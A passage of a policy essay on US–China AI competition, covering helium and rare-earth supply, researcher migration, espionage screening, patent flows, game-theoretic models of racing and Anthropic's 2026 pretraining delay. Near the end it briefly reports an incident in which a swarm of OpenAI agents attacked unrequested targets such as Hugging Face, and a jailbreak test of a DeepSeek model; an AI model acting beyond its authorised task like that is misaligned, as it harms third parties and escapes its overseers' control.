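Helium is also hard to stockpile. Suppliers ship it as an extremely cold liquid that slowly warms up, and after about six weeks the gas starts to escape from its container. Few places can store large amounts of helium for long, whereas a company can keep germanium in a warehouse for years.

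The United States is the largest helium producer, so its chip factories were less exposed than those in Asia. But South Korea, whose companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory in American AI chips, bought much of its helium from Qatar. China also relied on Qatari helium, although it could buy more from Russia without shipping it through the strait. The closure therefore threatened chip production for both superpowers.

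The helium shortage probably raised costs more than it reduced chip output. Chipmakers use only about a quarter of the world's helium, and the gas is a tiny part of the cost of a chip, so they can outbid welders and balloon sellers for what remains. If China withheld its rare earths, less than a tenth of the world's refining capacity would be left, and even the highest bidders might go short.

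## Do rival states gain or lose skilled researchers?

Researchers are harder for a state to keep than supplies such as helium, because they can resign. A scientist who takes a job in another country brings years of experience of which methods work, much of which nobody has written down. *Science Without Borders?* (Ganguli and MacGarvie, 2025) quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, as saying "the best way to send information is to wrap it up in a person". Replacing an experienced researcher takes most of a decade, counting a first degree and a doctorate.

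When a researcher moves to a rival country, the gap between the two countries also changes by two people. If one country has 100 researchers and its rival has 50, five retirements in the larger group narrow the gap from 50 to 45, but five moves to the rival narrow it to 40. Knowledge is different because the emigrants' old colleagues still have most of it, so the new country can gain far more knowledge than the old one loses.

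### How states compete for people

China's best-known recruitment programme, Thousand Talents, began in 2008 and added a branch for younger scientists in 2011. *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies China's economy, summarises research on scientists who publish in the most selective journals. The number who moved from foreign to Chinese institutions rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of all returnees came from the United States.

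The returnees also improved the work of people who had never left. After a scientist in China first wrote a paper with a returnee, the quality of that scientist's work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 per cent that year and 15 per cent after three years. The scientists in this comparison already had co-authors abroad, so the gain didn't come just from a first foreign contact. But the research covers chemistry, physics and the life sciences, and the benefits were weak in the life sciences, so AI laboratories may not gain as much.

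In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new petitions for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. Google can easily pay that for a leading researcher, but it is more than many universities pay a postdoctoral researcher in a year. Later guidance exempted most people already in the country, including students finishing American degrees, so the charge fell mainly on recruits from abroad. On 1 October 2025 China introduced its K visa for young foreign graduates in science and technology, who can apply without a job offer.

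American policy on Chinese students has changed direction several times. Since 2020 the government has barred Chinese graduate students whom it links to military research. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but in August Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 of them. Students starting a five-year doctorate can't be sure which policy will apply while they study.

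China also tries to keep its own experts at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to The Information, DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports.

A foreign company can also acquire a whole team by buying its employer. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved the business to Singapore. The Chinese government then blocked the deal. This kept the team's work from Meta, but it may persuade other Chinese founders to leave China before they build anything valuable enough for the government to block its sale.

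### Where AI researchers train and work

The best evidence on whether leading Chinese AI researchers stay in America is Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). It uses an earlier random sample of 175 papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of the 675 authors, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had moved elsewhere.

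That is a high retention rate after six years of worsening relations, although with only 100 people the true rate could be from about 79 to 92 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified institutions by where they are headquartered, so they would count someone at an American company's Beijing laboratory as having stayed.

The number of people who leave can also be misleading, because a few of them matter much more than the rest. One of the ten who left in six years was Yang Zhilin, who took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3. Moonshot's models compete with the best American ones.

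Some researchers doubt that such departures are as harmful as they look. In *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) complain that journalists explain why famous scientists leave but seldom ask how much the United States loses. The complaint is fair for a scientist near the end of a career, but much weaker for Yang, who built Moonshot after he left.

The larger change is among people who never come to the United States. Conference data show how quickly China's position has improved:

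| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began their careers in China | 29% | Nearly half | About half |
| Worked or studied at American institutions | 59% | 42% | – |
| Worked or studied at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | – |
| Share of those with Chinese first degrees who were in China | 37% | – | Nearly 70% |

The figures for 2019 and 2022 come from the Paulson Institute's samples, which Sheehan and Zhuang describe. Those for 2025 are The Economist's, as reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The two organisations may have selected authors differently, but the share of China's graduates who stayed has risen too much for a difference in selection to explain all of it.

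American institutions have meanwhile come to rely more on Chinese graduates, who made up 27 per cent of their leading researchers in 2019 and 38 per cent in 2022, according to Paulson Institute figures in Sheehan and Zhuang's article and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. This figure can rise even as a smaller share of Chinese graduates goes to America, because China is producing so many more researchers. For example, if the number of graduates grows from 100 to 250 and the share who go to America falls from 56 to 30 per cent, the number going still rises from 56 to 75.

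DeepSeek's staff show how much China can do with researchers it trained itself. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, traces the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. It identifies past or present employers for 271 of them, of whom 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. But 80 had worked or studied in the United States, and they were the most accomplished group by citations. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* therefore exaggerates when it describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China".

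Johnston and Zegart also report that 70 per cent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and they treat this as a sign that America has trouble keeping people. This isn't good evidence, because anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company is likely to live in China, so the sample mostly leaves out people who stayed in America. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by starting with people in America and tracking where they went.

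*Inside the AI Index* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, states that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. But the mobility measure in HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, so a fall could reflect more departures as well as fewer arrivals. The twelve-month average of net flow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

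Net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals fall only modestly. If 1,000 people arrive and 675 leave, the net flow is 325. If arrivals then fall by 15 per cent, to 850, and departures rise by 22 per cent, to 824, the net flow drops to 26. The underlying database also identifies talent only outside China, so it is a poor guide to movement between China and the United States. Still, the United States seems to be gaining far fewer AI researchers from the rest of the world than it did in 2022, which is a loss whether or not they go to China instead.

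More recent reports also show scientists leaving the United States for China. McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong of CNN counted at least 85 scientists who had left American posts for full-time jobs at Chinese institutions since the start of 2024, including more than half a dozen AI experts. More than half of the 85 moved in 2025. More than a dozen very prominent scientists had followed in 2026 by September, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). AI researchers have been slower to leave than some other scientists, probably partly because Silicon Valley still often pays two or three times as much as large Chinese technology companies.

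### What the China Initiative did

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop economic espionage. According to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), it openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen, mostly over undisclosed links with Chinese institutions. Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year after his arrest, and the department ended the initiative in February 2022.

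Xie and colleagues searched publication records for scientists with Chinese surnames who had first published in the United States and later moved abroad. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, which summarises their work, reports that 900 such scientists left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The share going to China rose from 48 to 67 per cent. Departures increased by 75 per cent after the initiative began.

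The initiative didn't cause all of this. Departures had been growing steadily for years, and by 2018 junior scientists were already returning to China four to five times as often as in 2005–2010. The number of Chinese scientists in America was also growing, so more would have left each year even if each one had been as likely to stay as before.

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin and found that 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States and 45 per cent of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. They warn that frightened scientists were probably more likely to answer. Scientists who think about leaving may also stay, and 89 per cent still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

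*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence of cause because it uses comparison groups. It applies difference-in-differences to hundreds of thousands of scientists' online CVs and to publication records. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who did enter became 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. Many of those who went elsewhere chose other English-speaking countries, so not all of the researchers America lost went to China.

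Together, these two effects reduce the supply of new researchers more than either does alone. Suppose that 100 Chinese students used to come and 87 of them stayed, but now 85 come and about 71 stay. The number who stay has fallen by 18 per cent. This barely changes the total number of researchers in the first year, but the losses add up over a decade.

Flynn and colleagues also found that ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 8 to 11 per cent less productive and 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing. Scientists in China who had relied on American research lost little or no output. On this evidence, the tension hurt American science much more than Chinese science.

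Two other studies compared American scientists who had collaborators in China with those whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, followed more than 113,000 life scientists after the National Institutes of Health began its own investigations in 2018. Those with collaborators in China published only 2.1 per cent fewer papers in the main medical database but received 10.1 per cent fewer citations. The study found only suggestive evidence that these scientists were more likely to emigrate.

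*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covered more fields, including computing. It matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 who hadn't worked with China. Those with Chinese co-authors later received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of them were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the others.

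Some scientists responded by changing subject. Chen, for example, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Such moves work against a government that wants better chips, because they take experts out of semiconductor research. Changing subject offset much of the funding loss in less sensitive fields but didn't help in sensitive ones, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware.

None of these studies is specifically about AI. A scientist who joins a secretive AI company may also stop publishing, and would then appear to have left research. American universities kept hiring computer scientists of Chinese descent. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) identified 1,078 such professors, about half of whom had entered American academia after 2018. The paper treats the small number of older professors as a sign of damage, but rapid hiring would produce the same pattern.

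### Patents filed in each direction

Knowledge also moves between countries without anyone emigrating. An inventor who wants protection abroad has to file a patent application there, which makes the details of the invention public. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, counted filings in about 39,000 technical fields from 2015 to 2020. After January 2018, when the trade conflict began, American filings in China fell by about 5 per cent overall, while Chinese filings in the United States hardly changed.

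The average does not show the large falls in some fields. American filings in China dropped sharply in 11.8 per cent of fields, and Chinese filings in the United States in 8.6 per cent. These falls were about 48 per cent (1 − e^(−0.662)) and 36 per cent (1 − e^(−0.453)) respectively. Yang and colleagues give them as 66 and 45 per cent, but those figures are logarithmic coefficients that have not been converted to percentage changes.

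Even these smaller figures may be misleading, because the method grouped fields by how their filings had changed, which made it likely to find a group with large falls. It also found a group in which American filings rose by about 65 per cent. Yang and colleagues still found a decline when they tested the result against filings from and to other places. Declines were more likely in fields that depended heavily on basic science and in those where China had nearly caught up.

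The data end before the chip controls of October 2022. They also don't fully measure what the two countries learn from each other, since a company may file fewer patents in a country just because it expects fewer sales there. Citations suggest that China was already relying less on American science. Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016, scientists in China cited American research less, especially the newest work, while Americans cited Chinese research as often as before. Chinese scientists may have been reading less American work, or just crediting it less.

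American and Chinese researchers still write papers together more often than those of any other two countries, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Losing such partners can hurt China too, since among firms on the Entity List, patenting fell only at those with American co-inventors.

### Whether screening for spies drives people away

Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* argues that security policies alienate the Chinese scientists America needs. If so, investigations could start a reinforcing loop in which they drive some researchers to leave, China's laboratories improve, and officials in Washington see a greater threat and order more investigations.

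The evidence supports the first step, but investigations probably aren't the main cause. Flynn and colleagues found that many of the effects began around 2016, two years before the China Initiative. The effects also reached people investigators had little reason to suspect, such as ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries. Applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states, although federal law is the same everywhere. Flynn and colleagues conclude that students and scientists were reacting to hostility in general. Ending an investigation programme might therefore bring few of them back while politicians keep describing China as an enemy.

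The loop also seems much weaker for people with good jobs in American AI. Most of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers stayed through the China Initiative, the pandemic and years of visa trouble. Students are easier to deter because they haven't yet built a career in America. ICAS's *Coming Home* describes a survey in which Chinese science and engineering students were roughly split between staying and returning. A decade earlier, 87 per cent of Chinese doctoral graduates had stayed. The difference is large, though it is risky to compare students' plans with what graduates did.

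The case for screening is that some people steal. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while secretly setting up his own company in China. He had also applied to a Chinese talent programme. A rival that obtained such documents could save years of expensive trial and error.

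The China Initiative was poorly suited to catching people like Ding because it focused on universities, where scientists publish most of what they discover. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) found little or no evidence that the initiative had uncovered trade secrets going to China. Thorp edits the *Science* journals and speaks for researchers who benefit from openness, but the records of the academic cases mostly support him.

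Suppose screening drives away 20 researchers who would each have been worth $5 million to the country, a loss of $100 million. If a stolen secret would cost $2 billion, screening is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 5 percentage points. Nobody knows the real numbers. Ganguli and MacGarvie note in the published version of their work that economists have measured the economic benefits of open science much better than its effects on national security.

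The calculation favours measures that protect secrets without frightening many people. A company can limit who opens its most valuable files and watch for unusual copying by anyone, whatever their ancestry. Ding had legitimate access as an employee, so a background check when Google hired him might have found nothing. Monitoring what employees copy would also catch a thief who had no connection with China.

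Chinese restrictions could start a similar loop. A researcher in California who hears that DeepSeek holds employees' passports may hesitate to take a job there, even if the pay and the research are good. If travel limits discourage people from returning, they make Beijing's recruitment programmes more expensive, but no study has examined whether they do.

### When AI does more of the research

Coding agents already do much of the engineering in AI laboratories, which may make the number of human researchers less important. Suppose a laboratory's output is proportional to

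*P*ᵃ × *M*¹⁻ᵃ

where *P* is the number of people, *M* is the amount of work its AI systems can do, and *a* is the importance of people. If *a* is 0.7, losing a tenth of the staff reduces output by about 7 per cent. If *a* falls to 0.3, the same loss costs only 3 per cent. AI systems need chips to run, so a country with plenty of compute could more easily replace the researchers it lost.

Compute would also make a country more attractive to the researchers who still mattered. A researcher who could direct hundreds of AI agents would get much less done in a laboratory that has enough compute to run only a few. Chip controls might therefore help the United States keep researchers, even while its visa policy discourages them from coming.

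But automation makes each remaining expert more valuable to a rival. If twenty people know how to organise a laboratory's automated research, hiring one of them could help a rival more than hiring fifty ordinary engineers does today. Theft would also do more damage. Ding took documents that other engineers would have had to study and apply, whereas someone who stole a model capable of doing research could run it around the clock once they had enough chips. That strengthens the case for guarding model weights closely.

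It also makes mistakes in screening more harmful. In June 2026, Washington restricted access to Anthropic's models, even for foreign nationals inside the United States. If governments restrict research models in the same way, a laboratory may have to keep its foreign scientists away from the tool that does most of its work. It would then lose much of the benefit of employing them, even if none left the country.

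## Does a larger lead allow caution or provoke haste?

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI think that a larger lead would also make AI safer. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if Chinese models were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release new models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic therefore wants Washington to tighten its controls and secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Supporters of mutual restraint expect that trying to get that far ahead would make both sides hurry, which is part of their argument that a race is self-defeating.

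Two mathematical models help to explain when each side would be right.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

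A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility towards the rival. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level at least 0.3 lower, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the hostility between the teams. The runner-up therefore lets the leader win if *s* is at most 0.3/*e*. If hostility is 0.6, the leader can choose a safety level as high as 0.5 and still win, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

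In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the hostility between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is whatever remains:

| Leader's margin | Hostility 0.25 | Hostility 0.5 | Hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is good support for Anthropic's argument. With hostility at 0.5, widening the lead from 0.1 to 0.5 removes the risk entirely.

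But holding back a rival could increase hostility as well as the lead. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and hostility is 0.4, so it can maintain a safety level of 0.5. A chip ban then widens the lead to 0.3 but doubles hostility to 0.8. The safety level falls to 0.375, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. A policy that widens the lead by half makes the race safer only if it raises hostility by less than half. Nobody has measured hostility between Washington and Beijing on such a scale, and Armstrong and colleagues treat it as fixed.

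In this model, the leader's margin is its lead over the runner-up, and an American laboratory's runner-up is usually another American laboratory. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

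Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams are equally hostile to one another, but their reasoning also works if they aren't. The leader's safety level then depends on the rival with the smallest ratio of lead to hostility. Suppose an American laboratory is 0.1 ahead of an American competitor, with hostility of 0.2, and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese one, with hostility of 0.5. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.8, so the American competitor limits the leader's safety level to 0.5. Pushing the Chinese laboratory further back would not raise that level, but a safety rule that applied to both American companies might.

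### What rivals know about each other

Knowing more about the competition usually makes this race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum. A higher maximum means that ability counts for more and cutting corners counts for less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability | Hostility | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
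|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about its position gains only a small chance of winning by cutting safety, and it risks causing a disaster in a race it might have won anyway. If it knows that a rival is close behind, it has a much stronger reason to cut safety. Adding competitors usually raises the risk too. With a maximum capability of 1, hostility of 1 and full knowledge, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent.

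This is awkward for supporters of mutual restraint, because inspectors would tell each country how close the other was. But inspections could also reduce hostility, and an agreement could set a minimum level of safety, which the model does not include.

The result about wide leads depends on an assumption. In the model, winning by more brings no extra reward, so a team has nothing better to do with a spare margin than use it for safety. A real company could use the same margin to serve more customers, earn more money or get further ahead. The model is therefore better evidence that a lead allows caution than that the leader will choose it.

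It also assumes that each gain in safety slows progress by an equal amount. Parrack doubts this, because carelessness can also cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. If care prevents setbacks like these, even a laboratory with a narrow lead can take some precautions without falling behind.

### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion about two states that are both close to deploying AGI. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each state, *I* the cost of deploying it and *S* the share of the benefits that goes to the state that comes second. The expected payoffs are:

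First: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A disaster would hurt both states equally, so (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both lines. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*, and *D* has disappeared. The cost of disaster therefore has no effect on whether a state would rather be first or second. If *V* is 100, *π* is 50 per cent, *I* is 10 and the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are:

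| Cost of disaster to each state | Going first | Coming second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1,000 | −460 | −500 | 40 |
| 10,000 | −4,960 | −5,000 | 40 |

In this example, each state would rather go first whenever AGI is worth more than 20. But if a disaster would do 1,000 in harm, deploying AGI brings an expected gain only when it is worth more than 1,020. The range between those values is the "suicide region", where a state deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so. The region widens as the harm from a disaster increases.

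The comparison assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AI. If both waited, neither would lose anything, which is far better than −460. The paper contrasts its result with a RAND model of the period before a race begins, in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. The size of the disaster can therefore still discourage a state from deploying if it thinks its rival might hold back.

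A secure lead also makes the harm from a disaster matter again in the leader's decision. The paper assumes that the chance of a safe AGI rises with the time *t* spent on safety research, following 1 − exp(−*λt*). If *λ* is 0.5 a year, the chance of disaster is 61 per cent after one year and 37 per cent after two. A leader that has done one year of research, and knows its rival can't deploy anything for another year, can spend that year on safety too. This reduces its expected loss by about 239 units if a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, and by ten times as much if it would mean a loss of 10,000.

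So far this agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that a wide lead permits caution. But the paper adds a danger their model leaves out, which is that if the trailing state learns the leader is about to win, it may deploy an unsafe AI of its own to avoid losing everything. A large lead could then make the leader careful and its rival reckless, especially near the end of the race.

States can have more reason to rush if each believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose each state thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has only 40 per cent. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, the advantage of going first rises from 40 to 140, and if it counts as a loss of 10,000, the advantage rises to 1,040. The worse a state thinks a disaster would be, the more reason it has to hurry, as long as it trusts itself more than its rival.

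A commenter under StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic in much this way, arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly and perhaps 60 per cent when someone else does. The argument is reasonable if the percentages are right, but every competitor can make it about itself.

The paper's remedy is to share the benefits. In the example with a disaster cost of 1,000, the two states would wait as long as was best for both only if the one that came second received at least 49.5 per cent of the benefits. Sharing that much would remove most of the advantage of having a lead. An agreement to slow down raises the same problem, because China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place, according to *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026).

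### Competition as an argument against rules

American companies and politicians have often cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban did not become law. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Against racing to AGI* points out that OpenAI also used the race to argue against copyright rules.

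Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that sacrificing regulation for speed makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and the extra speed helps national security more than the lost oversight harms it. He doubts all three. For example, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This narrowing is a good reason not to give up safety for a temporary lead, but supporters of denial could reply that it is also a reason to make the lead last. His claim that good rules can help innovation is less certain, because much of the research concerns environmental regulation.

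America's large lead in compute didn't stop politicians from treating safety rules as dispensable. But its lead in models was only a few months, so the episode doesn't show what they would do with the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants.

Although China is behind, it has not behaved as if it were in an all-out race. Lawfare points to its reluctance to buy H200 chips and its requirement that AI models be reviewed before release. More than 700 models had completed this review by the end of 2025. But the reviews don't seem to have made Chinese models hard to misuse. Anthropic cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Being behind may explain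 some of this, but so may differences in law, money and priorities.

### Anthropic's delay

In September 2026 a leading American developer began to argue publicly for going slower. Amodei (2026) made the case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attacks did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

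One objection to slowing down is that safety researchers need more advanced models to study, so a delay would hold them back as well. Amodei accepts that this was true in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He thinks current models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work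 on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

The six-week delay to Anthropic's training run will probably hold back its progress by less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about 1 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months, whereas the full six weeks would be 12 to 23 per cent. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold. Lifland thinks the forecast is slightly too low.

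Waiting before using a new model for research could do more, because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts assume that developers keep to the waits throughout the period when AI research speeds itself up:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all office work |
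|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The forecasts are very uncertain, but it makes sense that a short wait after every new model would add up to more than a single late start would.

The timing of Anthropic's delay somewhat supports the idea that a lead allows caution. Parekh says the American lead had recently grown, and the commenter who defended Anthropic thinks its leaders now worry less about China catching up. But Amodei's stated reasons for the delay were faster progress and a frightening incident. The incident also counts somewhat against the suicide-region model, which predicts that a limited disaster won't slow a race. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for a slower pace afterwards, though calling for one is much easier than keeping to it.

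Amodei still opposes a complete pause, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He says staying ahead helps Anthropic persuade other companies to copy its safety practices, but admits that it also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence with safety standards that are far too low. On this view, a leader can do harm by making its rivals hurry, even if it improves their safety practices.

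### How much lead there is to spend

Parrack and Lifland disagree about whether America's lead is large enough to make AI safe. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to reach an agreement with China. If that failed, he would have the United States go as slowly as it could without losing.

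Parrack measures the lead in compute instead of months. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could then match the Chinese laboratory's research with about 29 per cent of its compute, leaving the other 71 per cent for safety, security and customers.

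But an American laboratory that slowed down alone would fall behind its American competitors. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank. They would have little need for the government's help if the lead over China were enough to let each company slow down on its own.

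War games offer a little more evidence. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies, deciding what to develop and whether to cooperate. People who ran 43 of these games reported in 2024 that AI races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. This fits the case for restraint, but the players knew nothing real was at stake, and the games were not designed to compare large leads with small ones. A better test would give some groups a lead of three months and others two years, then record how much each leader spent on safety.

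### Signs that a leader spent its lead on safety

A late training run is weak evidence by itself. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would now use its chips to refine those models, as it might have done anyway. Better security is also ambiguous evidence, because even a company that cared only about winning would want to stop rivals from stealing its models.

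It would be more convincing if Anthropic used its chips for safety experiments during those six weeks, and if its next model came out later than it otherwise would have. Outsiders can't easily check either. Anthropic has begun to work with independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could report whether the run was ready to start in November and what Anthropic used the chips for instead.

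Researchers would need to compare many releases to learn whether larger leads cause more caution. For each model, they could record how far ahead the laboratory was when it finished the model and how long it tested the model before using it. If Anthropic's argument for chip controls is right, testing should take longer as the lead over China grows, even when there has been no recent accident and American competitors are close behind. If testing takes just as long regardless of the lead, laboratories are probably using their lead for something other than caution.

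Anthropic will face a harder choice in January if its alignment and security still fall short of the standard it set and a competitor has just released a better model. Delaying again would hurt it much more than the first six-week delay did.
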